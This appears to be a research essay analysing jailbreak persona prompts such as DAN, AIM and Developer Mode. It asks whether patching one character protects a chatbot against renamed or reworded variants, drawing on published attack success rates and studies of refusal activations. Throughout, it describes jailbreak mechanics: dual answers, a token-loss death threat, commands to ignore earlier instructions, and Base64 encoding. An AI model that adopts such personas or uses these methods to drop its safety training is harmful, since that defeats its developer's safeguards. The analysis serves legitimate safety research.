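# Patching Named Jailbreak Personas: DAN, AIM and Whether a Fix for One Character Protects Against the Next

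## Persona prompts, patches and the prediction being tested

A persona prompt asks a chatbot to answer as a named character who supposedly has none of the chatbot's rules. Users began sharing such prompts within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The best-known character is DAN, short for "do anything now"; AIM is another. Persona prompts are one kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to produce material that its developer trained it to withhold. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared up to December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, and identified 1,405 jailbreaks among them.

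Developers blocked the popular persona prompts, and users brought them back under new names or in new words. Whether blocking one character protects a model against the next depends on whether the model learned to react to the character, the wording, or the request that comes with them.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pre-training, a developer adjusts a large language model's parameters until it assigns high probability to each next word in a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model has no rules about what it will discuss. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a simple way to turn a base model into a chatbot. The developer writes a preamble describing a helpful assistant, adds some sample dialogue, and places the user's message at the end. The model continues the script, and the lines it writes for the assistant are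 the chatbot's replies. Without further training, such a chatbot is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text.

Refusals come mostly from the next stage, post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations, including harmful requests followed by polite refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Some developers have another model do the rating. These methods are still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a new assistant from the AI developer Reflection, describes targeted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the company's safety guidelines.

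### What a persona prompt does, and how to measure it

A typical DAN prompt tells the chatbot that it is now DAN, repeats several times that DAN need not follow the developer's policies, and asks for answers in DAN's voice. Some versions add a points system in which DAN loses points for refusing. The user then adds a harmful request in plain language, so any effect the prompt has comes from the text around the request.

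The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests that the model answers when a given prompt accompanies them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, write it as a function of the persona:

ASR(*p*) = average over harmful requests *q* of *U*(*p*, *q*)

Here *U*(*p*, *q*) is 1 if a judge finds the model's reply to request *q* under persona *p* unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The value depends heavily on the judge's standard. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply answered the question, so explaining what a botnet is did not count when the question was how to build one. Other researchers count any reply that stays on topic.

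The baseline rate is the share of the same requests that the model answers without a persona prompt. It can be high. Shen and colleagues built their question set from OpenAI's list of disallowed uses, which included political lobbying and legal advice as well as crime, and GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions with no jailbreak. Their jailbreak prompts had an average ASR of 68.5% on that model, so the prompts account for about 27 points of it.

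### Two kinds of patch

A patch is any change by the developer that makes a known persona prompt stop working. The developer can retrain the model by adding the prompt to the post-training data, with refusals as the desired replies, and then release the updated model. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that screens the user's input or the model's output.

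*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the filter route with six jailbreak strategies, giving a defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model wrote about a thousand imitations per strategy, and the researchers used these, along with harmless queries, to fine-tune a classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. They also had a language model write text-matching rules. The rules did well on new attacks of the kinds already seen, but their performance fell much more than the classifier's when the researchers altered the attacks.

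A persona prompt that gets past a filter reveals little about how safety training works inside the model, because a filter has no assistant character for the prompt to displace. A filter on outputs may never receive the persona prompt. Users usually see only that a prompt has stopped working, and cannot tell whether a filter or safety training stopped it.

### Refusal as a trait of the assistant character

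On the character-bound account, safety training taught the assistant character to refuse, so refusals weaken when the model plays someone else. Shanahan and colleagues explain that training on novels, screenplays, interviews and news articles enables a model to continue the lines of a vast number of characters, and that the conversation so far determines which part it plays at any moment. The developer's description of that part is necessarily brief. Text from the user can extend or overwrite it and steer the chatbot into a part its designers never intended.

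Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state the idea explicitly in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hypothesize that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say they are unsure how complete this explanation is. Near-gibberish strings found by automated search can also break a model's refusals, which is awkward for the hypothesis because no character is involved. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings corrupt the model's rendition of the Assistant.

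The best argument for the account comes from measurements inside models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers) for each. The roles varied mainly along a line from consultants and reviewers at one end to ghosts and bards at the other, and the models' default behaviour sat close to the consultant end. The researchers then paired harmful questions with prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the consultant end reduced harmful answers significantly. A gentler version, applied only when the activations strayed too far, cut them by nearly 60% in two of the models without hurting performance on tests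 of ability. Because the prompts and questions were identical throughout, this is causal evidence that character matters, though some 40% of the harmful answers remained. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character.

Distance from the Assistant only partly explains how harmful a persona's answers are. In the same study, a model playing an angel and a model playing a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), by contrast, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona initially followed harmful requests more often than the same models without one, but also refused more harmless requests, which would not happen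 if the persona had simply dropped the rules.

Reflection acts on this view by requiring that training keep Beam's identity as an AI assistant fixed. Beam's reinforcement learning included adversarial attempts to talk the model out of that identity.

### Refusal as recognition of familiar text

On the wording-bound account, a patch recognises familiar text and fails when the text changes, whoever the character is. The account comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which named the problem "mismatched generalization". Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training never covered. The paper's clearest example used Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 3% of 32 harmful requests written plainly and 34% of the same requests in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5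 Turbo mostly could not follow Base64, so the weakness came with the ability to read the code.

A patch is a small amount of further safety training on examples the developer takes from prompts already in circulation. If the original training generalised narrowly, there is little reason to expect the patch to generalise more broadly. Researchers still make this argument. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting the patterns in its training data. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, say that fine-tuning on pairs of jailbreaks and refusals makes a model's safety depend on known attacks, so developers must keep collecting new ones.

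However, the Base64 result does not show whether a DAN prompt with a different name and some reworded sentences would get past a patch. Encoded text is far from anything in the safety data, while the altered prompt is ordinary English and close to the original.

Wei and colleagues also offer a rival explanation of why persona prompts work, which they call competing objectives. DAN prompts give many detailed instructions and ask the model to open its reply with DAN's name. The model has been trained to follow instructions, and once it has begun a reply in character, it is unlikely to continue with a refusal. If this is right, persona prompts work because of their commands, not their characters. One pair of results on GPT-4 gives this explanation some support. With the same character both times, a persona prompt called Evil Confidant succeeded on none of the 32 requests as a user's message,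 but on 53% when the researchers put it in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A test of how changing the character affects success therefore has to keep the commands around it fixed.

### Refusal as a judgement of the request

On the request-based account, the model judges what the user asks for, regardless of character or wording, so a patch should protect widely. Li and colleagues give this its formal statement, the structural separation hypothesis. For any harmful request *q* and any persona *p*,

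P(safe reply | *p*, *q*) ≈ P(safe reply | *q*)

They mean this as a property that an ideal model would have and current models lack. They train a model towards it by having it refuse while playing 100 different characters.

The best reason to think a patch might come close to this ideal is that models seem to represent a harmful request as harmful even when a persona prompt gets them to comply. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's average activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the model's internal space that tracks harmfulness when measured at the end of the user's request and refusal when measured just before the reply begins. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the two are largely independent. Successful DAN prompts left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, while an attack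 that rewrites the request itself did the opposite. The DAN prompts therefore broke the link between the harmfulness signal and refusal, and in principle a patch could repair that link for every character at once. Fine-tuning the model to tie the two signals together cut the average ASR across the paper's attacks by a factor of 4.67.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction corresponding to a "compliant" persona and added it to the activations of the same Llama model. Refusals of 313 forbidden requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. When they removed the persona component at a late layer, refusals returned to 96.8%. Removing a random component instead, two layers later, had no effect. They conclude that the content of the request determines whether a refusal forms, and the persona determines whether it reaches the output. This partly supports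 both the request-based and the character-bound accounts. However, the compliant direction was almost perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, so a model can become compliant without moving far from its default character, which counts against a simple version of the character-bound account.

The evidence deserves less weight because Zhong and Li altered activations directly instead of using persona prompts, and they studied only two small models. Under the compliant persona, 56% of Llama's replies were incoherent, while 42% actually complied. Neither paper shows what an ordinary patch does. Training a model to refuse one DAN prompt may strengthen the link between harm and refusal, or may only teach it something about DAN.

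### What each account predicts

Suppose a developer patches a single persona prompt, which has one character and one wording. A tester can then try four prompts: the patched one, the same character in new words, a new character in the old words, and a new character in new words. Below, "blocked" means that a prompt's success rate falls about as much as the patched prompt's did, and "works" means that it stays about the same as before the patch.

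| | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same character** | Character-bound: blocked<br>Wording-bound: blocked<br>Request-based: blocked | Character-bound: blocked<br>Wording-bound: works<br>Request-based: blocked |
| **New character** | Character-bound: works<br>Wording-bound: blocked<br>Request-based: blocked | Character-bound: works<br>Wording-bound: works<br>Request-based: blocked |

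The character-bound predictions assume that the patch teaches the model how one character behaves. DAN now refuses however the user introduces him, but a character absent from the training data does not. On the wording-bound account, the patch applies to the text of the prompt, so putting a new name in the old paragraphs changes little, while a thorough rewrite gets through even if the character is still DAN. On the request-based account, neither change affects whether the model refuses.

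A revived prompt on its own does little to distinguish these accounts. If users changed both the name and the text, the prompt belongs in the bottom right cell, where it should work under both the character-bound and wording-bound accounts. Its return is therefore evidence only against the request-based account. Separating the other two requires comparing cells, and the informative cells are those where only one thing changed. DAN's reissues under new version numbers kept the character and changed the text, so they at least fall in an informative cell.

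Jailbreak personas are hard to sort into old and new. Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreak prompts by how similar their text was, and the most distinctive terms in one group included AIM, UCAR and RayX, so users evidently put new names into old text. It is debatable whether a renamed character with the same description counts as new. A convincing test would change who the character is and keep the surrounding commands the same.

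A patch could also block all four prompts without the model judging requests at all. Marks and colleagues argue that each training example teaches a model what sort of character the Assistant is. A model trained to refuse DAN might learn that the Assistant does not play such characters, and then refuse every persona prompt, whatever the user asks for. Something like this may have happened to Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. But it also refused a harmless control request when a role-play prompt came with it. Other attacks still worked on it, with at least one succeeding for each harmful request. A test of the request-based account therefore needs harmless requests as well, because a model that judges the request should still answer those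 in character.

### Patch transfer

Real results will seldom be as clean as "blocked" and "works". Patch transfer puts a number on how far a patch reaches. It is the fall in success of unseen persona prompts after a patch, divided by the fall in success of the patched ones:

patch transfer = (unseen ASR before − unseen ASR after) / (patched ASR before − patched ASR after)

In an invented example, a patch lowers the success rate of the patched prompt from 0.80 to 0.10 and that of an unseen prompt from 0.80 to 0.60. Transfer is the unseen prompt's drop divided by the patched prompt's drop, or 0.20 / 0.70, which is about 0.29. A value of 1 means that both success rates fell by the same amount, and 0 means that the unseen prompt's rate did not fall. For a known character in new words, transfer should be near 1 under the character-bound account and near 0 under the wording-bound account; for a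 new character in the old words, these predictions are reversed. Under the request-based account, transfer should be near 1 in every case.

The ratio can mislead if the unseen prompt didn't work before the patch, because its success rate then has no room to fall. The baseline rate also sets a practical floor. If the model answers 10% of the requests when asked plainly, the patched prompt's success rate in the example has fallen as far as anyone could expect. Both measurements must come from the same two versions of the model, so it helps when a developer keeps snapshots, which are dated versions that stay available unchanged.

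The closest thing to a published figure for transfer comes from Peng and colleagues. Their best filter cut the ASR of attacks like those it had seen by 99.6%, and of altered variants by 93.6%. If both sets of attacks had started from the same ASR, transfer would be about 0.94. But none of their six strategies centres on a named character, and their patch was a filter trained on thousands of machine-written imitations. A developer who retrains a model on the few DAN prompts in circulation has no particular reason to expect similar transfer.

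## DAN: one character revived under new version numbers

Users kept reviving DAN for most of 2023 by rewriting the prompt text around the character. If patches block a character, as the character-bound account holds, a patch for one version should have stopped the next. Yet enough new versions worked that users kept posting more. How strongly this counts against the account depends on why each version appeared and how many failed attempts went unreported.

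### From the first DAN to DAN 6.0

The first DAN prompt appeared in December 2022 on r/ChatGPT, Reddit's largest forum about the chatbot. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits it to Walker, a 22-year-old college student. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an online encyclopedia entry, dates the first instructions for creating a DAN to 15 December and names a different user. The two sources quote nearly identical opening lines, so they largely agree on what the prompt was. It asked for two answers to every question, one from the ordinary chatbot and one from DAN, and set a phrase for the user to say whenever the chatbot fell out of character.

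According to Know Your Meme, a user posted DAN 2.0 the next day, 16 December, to fix problems in the original. The creator of DAN 2.5 then found that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT break character. Users removing flaws in the prompt would explain both changes without a patch. DAN 3.0 came out on 9 January 2023, around the time that, according to Know Your Meme, OpenAI cracked down on jailbreaks.

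According to The Washington Post, some users noticed the crackdown within days of Walker's post, when the prompt stopped working. ChatGPT refused certain questions, including questions about covid-19, even while answering as DAN, and reminding it to stay in character had no effect. Reddit users reworded the prompt until it worked again, then posted the result under the next version number. By early February, Walker said, users had noticed that asking ChatGPT to "pretend" to be DAN was no longer enough.

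DAN 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on 4 February, added a threat. DAN began with 35 tokens, lost four for each refusal, and would cease to exist at zero. Users cannot shut ChatGPT down, but SessionGloomy and many others reported that the threat brought the chatbot back into character. The Post, which interviewed the computer scientist Luis Ceze, explained that a likely continuation of a death threat is a frightened, compliant reply. If so, DAN 5.0 was more effective because of the new situation in the script, since the character hardly changed.

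DAN 6.0 and SAM, short for "Simple DAN", both reached Reddit on 7 February, as Vice reported that month. Vice's reporters also tried DAN. ChatGPT agreed to play him, but when they asked for the worst word he knew, it replied that it was not programmed to be excessively harmful "even as DAN". This reply could have come from a patch that taught the model how DAN behaves, or from a model that judged each request on its merits. The reporters describe only two requests, and ChatGPT could not have met the second, for a government secret, anyway.

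### What OpenAI said

OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to either newsroom, so the evidence that it patched the character is mostly users' reports that prompts had stopped working. The company's practices make those reports plausible. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had told the Post in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Vice wrote that OpenAI appeared to have added filters by the time DAN 6.0 was out. The Post also cites a Time magazine report that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic text so that ChatGPT could learn to detect it. A detector trained on those labels would respond to the content of a reply, regardless of which character ChatGPT was playing.

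OpenAI was more forthcoming about jailbreaks in general. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing its models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points. A spokesperson told Metz that the company learns from how people use its technology, and that it may warn, suspend or ban users who keep sending prompts that break its policies. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told an interviewer that people jailbreak ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them enough control over it, and that they would have less need to as that control improved. None of these remarks shows which DAN prompts the company acted on, or when.

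Users can also mistake chance for a patch. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. A single user who gets a refusal after an earlier success has little evidence of a patch. The reports from January and February are stronger evidence because many people made them at once, but no one was repeating a fixed set of questions daily.

According to Know Your Meme, by 6 February Reddit users were asking whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to react to the name "DAN", and whether they should switch to another. The character-bound and wording-bound accounts differ on a similar question, but the press coverage offers only anecdotal evidence on it.

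### Later versions and other names

Users did try other names. Vice mentions PACO, which stood for "Personalized Assistant Computer Operations", and a character called Based. Deepgram, a speech-technology company, lists STAN ("Strive To Avoid Norms") and Maximum on its blog, and counts more than ten versions of DAN. DUDE was another persona closely related to DAN. SessionGloomy later wrote DAN Heavy, which told the chatbot to apply no moral judgement and to avoid its usual refusal phrases.

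In Developer Mode, the user tells ChatGPT that it has a special mode for developers and that the mode is now on, so the chatbot is supposed to be itself without its rules rather than a new character. If refusals weaken only when a model plays someone else, this should not work. A defender of the character-bound account can reply that "ChatGPT without its rules" is also a character, one that differs from the Assistant in a single respect. That reply lets the account cover Developer Mode but makes the account harder to test.

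DAN and Developer Mode prompts soon merged. Digital Trends' *What is a DAN prompt for ChatGPT?*, a later overview, describes a typical DAN prompt as one that claims ChatGPT has a hidden mode, asks for a normal reply and an unrestricted one, forbids apologies, and gives examples of the answers wanted. Many also had the chatbot confirm with a set phrase that the jailbreak had worked. The article's writer found no DAN prompt that still worked, and some that seemed to work only made ChatGPT rude.

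Not every new version of DAN was a response to a patch. When Pero asked SessionGloomy why he had written his own, for *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, he said it had been a while since the last DAN, "the whole jailbreaking field has been quiet", and he wanted to join the ranks of DAN's creators. Pero connects the remark with DAN Heavy, but SessionGloomy said he wrote his version a few months earlier, before jailbreaking was popular, which fits DAN 5.0 at least as well. Walker told the Post that DAN 5.0 was a response to the failure of older prompts. Both motives may have played a part. In any case, the number of DAN versions can't be used as a count of OpenAI's patches.

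### Sorting 1,405 prompts into families

Press reports cover the versions that became famous, but Shen and colleagues also collected the rest, from 14 individual forums, websites, datasets and servers on the chat platform Discord. They identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels, counting any post tagged "jailbreak" or "bypass" and everything on a forum or website devoted to jailbreaks. Two of the researchers reviewed the material extracted from Reddit. Three people also separately classified a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly. However, the labels reflect what posters meant the prompts to do, so the collection could include prompts that never worked.

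The researchers grouped the 1,405 jailbreaks by measuring the Levenshtein distance between every pair, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. Only about 4,500 of the 986,000 possible pairs (0.457%) passed. The Louvain algorithm then divided this network into 131 groups with many links inside them and few between them. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 groups, so the total does not depend much on the choice of algorithm. It could depend more on the 0.5 threshold, which the researchers set after looking at how the scores were distributed.

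The method compares letters without regard to meaning, so it groups prompts by wording rather than character. A DAN prompt rewritten from scratch lands in a new family, while a prompt that reuses DAN's old paragraphs for a new character stays in the old one. Both seem to have happened. "DAN" is among the ten most distinctive terms in four of the eleven largest families. In the family closest to the original, which Shen and colleagues call "Basic", the distinctive terms include both "dan" and "dude". As in AIM's family, users had put a new name into old text, which is the change that Reddit users were considering in February. The survey does not show whether the new name helped these prompts get past any safeguards.

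The most typical prompt in the Basic family keeps several sentences from the December 2022 original almost unchanged and adds a token system like the one in DAN 5.0. Basic prompts average 426 tokens (here, the word fragments that a model reads), while those in the Developer Mode family, which Shen and colleagues call "Advanced", average 934. The longer prompts use more techniques. They tell ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions, claim that its knowledge is out of date, and order it to make up an answer if it has none.

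Jailbreak prompts across the whole collection grew longer month by month, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates with stronger security features. This suggests that users responded to the updates by adding text. The extra text may not have helped much, since prompt length correlated only weakly with attack success rate (0.156), and that correlation could easily be chance.

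### When the families began and ended

The Basic family runs from 8 January to 11 October 2023, and the Developer Mode family from 8 February to 15 November. DAN first appeared on r/ChatGPT three weeks before 8 January, but the earliest jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected from that forum are from February, so they missed its first weeks there. For the same reason, their finding that variants reached other forums and Discord about a month after the first Basic prompt probably makes the spread look slower than it was.

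Shen and colleagues suggest that the Basic family may have died out because developers kept patching. The timing gives this mixed support. In their own tests, prompts from the main families worked about as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. The big drop came with the 6 November version, almost four weeks after the last Basic prompt. Other researchers did find a significant drop between March and June, for a different set of jailbreaks. ChatGPT's public website may also have run filters that did not apply in these tests of dated versions.

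The family of prompts using DAN's simplest form may also have faded because users had moved to other sites and could find newer jailbreaks. Until August 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than three quarters of them each month. Two of the newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT, where users had begun to package prompts with models and offer them as a service.

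### Who kept the prompts going

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 shared only one. Another 28 kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account, on Discord, posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A developer who patches a prompt therefore faces a few persistent people who notice when it stops working and try again, as well as the casual users who copy it.

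Prompt families that spread further lasted longer. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families reached two sources through two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the eleven largest reached seven sources through 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and acquire variants, while prompts that don't spread usually vanish soon after they appear.

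Some users tried to avoid patches by keeping prompts private. One large family of prompts, Anarchy, started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments in which members asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, so that the prompts would escape detection. Those users at least believed that OpenAI was reading public forums and blocking the prompts it found.

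### Four versions of DAN on one model

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tested 78 jailbreak prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collects them. Seventy of them asked ChatGPT to play a character, and four of the 78 were versions of DAN. They wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI disallows, and asked each one five times with every prompt, on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Three of the researchers judged by hand whether each reply contained prohibited content.

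| Prompt | Date Liu and colleagues give | Successes in all 200 attempts | Successes in the 150 that ChatGPT could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 |

The last column leaves out two of the eight uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions. Neither model ever refused those questions, with or without a jailbreak, so they added 50 successes to every prompt's count. Without those questions, DAN 5.0 worked 29% of the time and the other three versions 97% to 100%.

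Liu and colleagues do not say which model produced these scores, but it was almost certainly GPT-3.5 Turbo. Forty questions asked five times each make exactly 200 attempts, so the scores come from one model, not both. In the main results, which also don't name the model, role-play prompts alone succeeded 1,519 times on adult content. On GPT-4, all 78 prompts together succeeded only 1,354 times in that category, so the main results cannot come from GPT-4, and the DAN scores belong to the same part of the analysis.

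The date given for DAN 5.0 can't be the day the prompt was written, because Reddit users had it on 4 February and newspapers had covered it by the middle of the month. The researchers began collecting prompts from Jailbreak Chat on 11 February, and three versions share the date of 25 February, so the dates are probably when the prompts reached the website. Going by Reddit, OpenAI had about three more weeks to notice DAN 5.0 than the listed date suggests. The true ages of 7.0 and 8.6 are unclear.

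Liu and colleagues say that the older version scores lower because OpenAI gradually became aware of these prompts and started to ban them. If so, a patch would have cut one DAN prompt's success rate to 29%, while three others that described the same character in new words still worked almost every time. The patch would have given almost no protection against the new wordings, which would fit the wording-bound account.

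The same scores would also appear if DAN 5.0 had always been a weaker prompt. The researchers tested all four versions in one period on one model, so they have no score for DAN 5.0 from before any patch. That score is hard to recover now because the earliest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that researchers tested is from 1 March 2023, more than three weeks after DAN 5.0 appeared.

Reports from February suggest that DAN 5.0 may have been weak from the start. CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* noted that the prompt "doesn't always work". Pirate Wires' *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* called the results mixed and suggested that doubters outnumbered believers on Reddit by two to one. Its examples of success included a tame joke about women. However, the Post reported that many users had got DAN 5.0 to work. The apparent new filters that Vice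 reported came just after DAN 5.0, so OpenAI may already have acted by the time the doubters tried it.

DAN 5.0 achieved little over the baseline in the test. In *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, a 2024 revision of their paper, Liu, Deng and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 answered 78 of 200 plain questions. Excluding the two unrestricted uses leaves 28 of 150, or 19%, against 29% with DAN 5.0. The ten-point gap is uncertain because the 150 attempts are only 30 questions asked five times each. The revised paper covers two versions of GPT-3.5, but the 78 probably belongs to the March version, because the researchers describe the June version as refusing nearly every plain question outside one category. A patch could have reduced DAN 5.0 to about this level, or the prompt may never have done much.

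### What changed besides the number

Even with scores from before and after a patch, the four versions would not isolate the effect of new wording, because DAN's writers also added and removed instructions. A later version might succeed because its commands were better, not because its text was unfamiliar. In the same study, prompts that claimed extra privileges did best. Those that posed as a superior model succeeded 93.3% of the time and those that simulated a jailbreak 93.5%, against 87.4% for role play as a whole. The groups overlap and the best one contains only two prompts, so the difference is suggestive at most. But it gives a reason why DAN 9.0 might have beaten DAN 5.0 on a model that had been exposed to neither. Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives explanation gives another reason, because it implies that each DAN that added commands was a stronger attack, whatever OpenAI had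 done about the last one.

The revised paper compares earlier and later dated releases of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Jailbreak prompts as a group succeeded significantly less often on the later releases, so something made the models harder to jailbreak. But the paper reports this comparison by type of prompt, so it doesn't show whether a DAN that users had been sharing since February lost more of its effectiveness than a newer one. Tracking a single prompt through an update, as researchers could do with AIM, comes closer to measuring a patch.

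### The variants nobody posted

The record of DAN versions also leaves out failures, and better dates and scores would not fix this. Reddit users reworded the prompt until they thought it worked, then gave that version a number. The rewordings that failed got no number, and most were probably never posted.

This makes the run of DAN versions a poor guide to how widely a patch protected. Suppose a patch blocks 95% of the rewordings people might try, which most developers would consider good protection. If 100 users each try one, about five will get through, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. Users then have a next DAN to post, as they would if the patch had blocked only 5% of rewordings, though perhaps a day later.

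Selection continued after prompts became public. Metz describes how visitors to Jailbreak Chat voted prompts up or down according to how well they worked. Liu and colleagues picked from that site the prompts designed to get around ChatGPT's safety features, so their collection was not a representative sample of what people had tried. An early version that OpenAI had blocked completely might no longer have been visible when they collected the prompts.

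A jailbreak prompt's popularity seems to have been a weak guide to how well it worked. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the eleven large families on the March version of GPT-3.5, then 129 chosen at random from the small families. The obscure prompts had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 64.4%, only four points below the famous ones. An ASR above 95% was less common among the obscure prompts, at 12% compared with 27%, but that still amounted to 16 prompts, half of them from Discord. A developer who patched only the popular prompts would have had to rely on those fixes carrying over to the other 16.

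## AIM: the same persona prompt before and after an update

Nobody has a score for DAN 5.0 from before OpenAI could have reacted to it, but one exists for AIM, another persona prompt from early 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran AIM with the same questions on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered far fewer of them in June, but it also answered fewer without AIM, so OpenAI may not have patched AIM.

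### The most upvoted jailbreak

AIM stands for "always intelligent and Machiavellian". The prompt describes a story in which the chatbot plays Niccolò Machiavelli, the Renaissance political writer, who has created an unfiltered, amoral chatbot. AIM had more votes than any other prompt on Jailbreak Chat.

In the survey by Shen and colleagues, prompts in the family that includes AIM, UCAR and RayX date from 11 March to 7 December 2023.

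The March versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a fair "before" because OpenAI can hardly have trained either against AIM, unless the prompt had been circulating for some time before Shen and colleagues' sources picked it up. The family appeared on 11 March, ten days after the date of the GPT-3.5 version and three days before OpenAI released GPT-4. By 13 June, the date of the next versions, OpenAI had had three months to react to a prompt at the top of a public ranking.

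### The test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues compiled 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot should not answer directly. They sent each question to all four model versions, once on its own and once with the AIM prompt, with the models set to low randomness. They then labelled by hand which replies answered the question, because an automatic check would have struggled to judge this.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 | Change in points | Change as a share of March |
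|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% | −16 | −76% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% | −47 | −60% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% | +6 | +300% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% | −4 | −4% |

The table covers 100 questions, so GPT-3.5's fall from 100 to 96 is a difference of four questions and may be noise. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion-survey questions, between 2.8% and 7.0% of its answers changed. OpenAI's changes to GPT-3.5 between March and June didn't stop AIM. The large fall for that model came with the November 2023 version.

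GPT-4's 47-point drop is much too large to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI probably gave the June version a stronger safety layer, and they conclude that GPT-4's update defended better against jailbreaks than GPT-3.5's did.

### Signs of a general tightening

A general tightening is an update that makes a model refuse more often, whatever the prompt. It would lower AIM's success rate even if OpenAI did not know about AIM.

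The plain questions are the best check on whether the update singled out AIM, and they show no sign that it did. GPT-4 lost 47 of its 78 answers with AIM (60%) and 16 of its 21 answers without it (76%). If AIM's answer rate had also fallen by 76%, it would have dropped to about 19% instead of 31%. On this measure AIM held up slightly better than plain asking, but I wouldn't rely on the difference, because if GPT-4 had answered three more plain questions in June, the 76% would have been 62%.

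GPT-4, the model whose defence against AIM improved, also became less likely to answer harmless questions with no jailbreak attached. Chen and colleagues gave it 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. It offered an opinion on 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. The June version refused one question on the grounds that it was subjective. GPT-3.5 continued to answer nearly all of them.

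In March, GPT-4 refused 79 of the 100 questions when they came without AIM, and adding AIM raised the number of answers by 57. Assuming that AIM never turned an answer into a refusal, it overturned 72% of the refusals. On the same assumption, it overturned 26 of 95 refusals in June, or 27%. Had AIM still overturned 72% of refusals in June, GPT-4 would have answered about 74% of the questions with it. The update must therefore have made refusals harder to overturn with AIM, as well as making GPT-4 refuse more questions asked without it.

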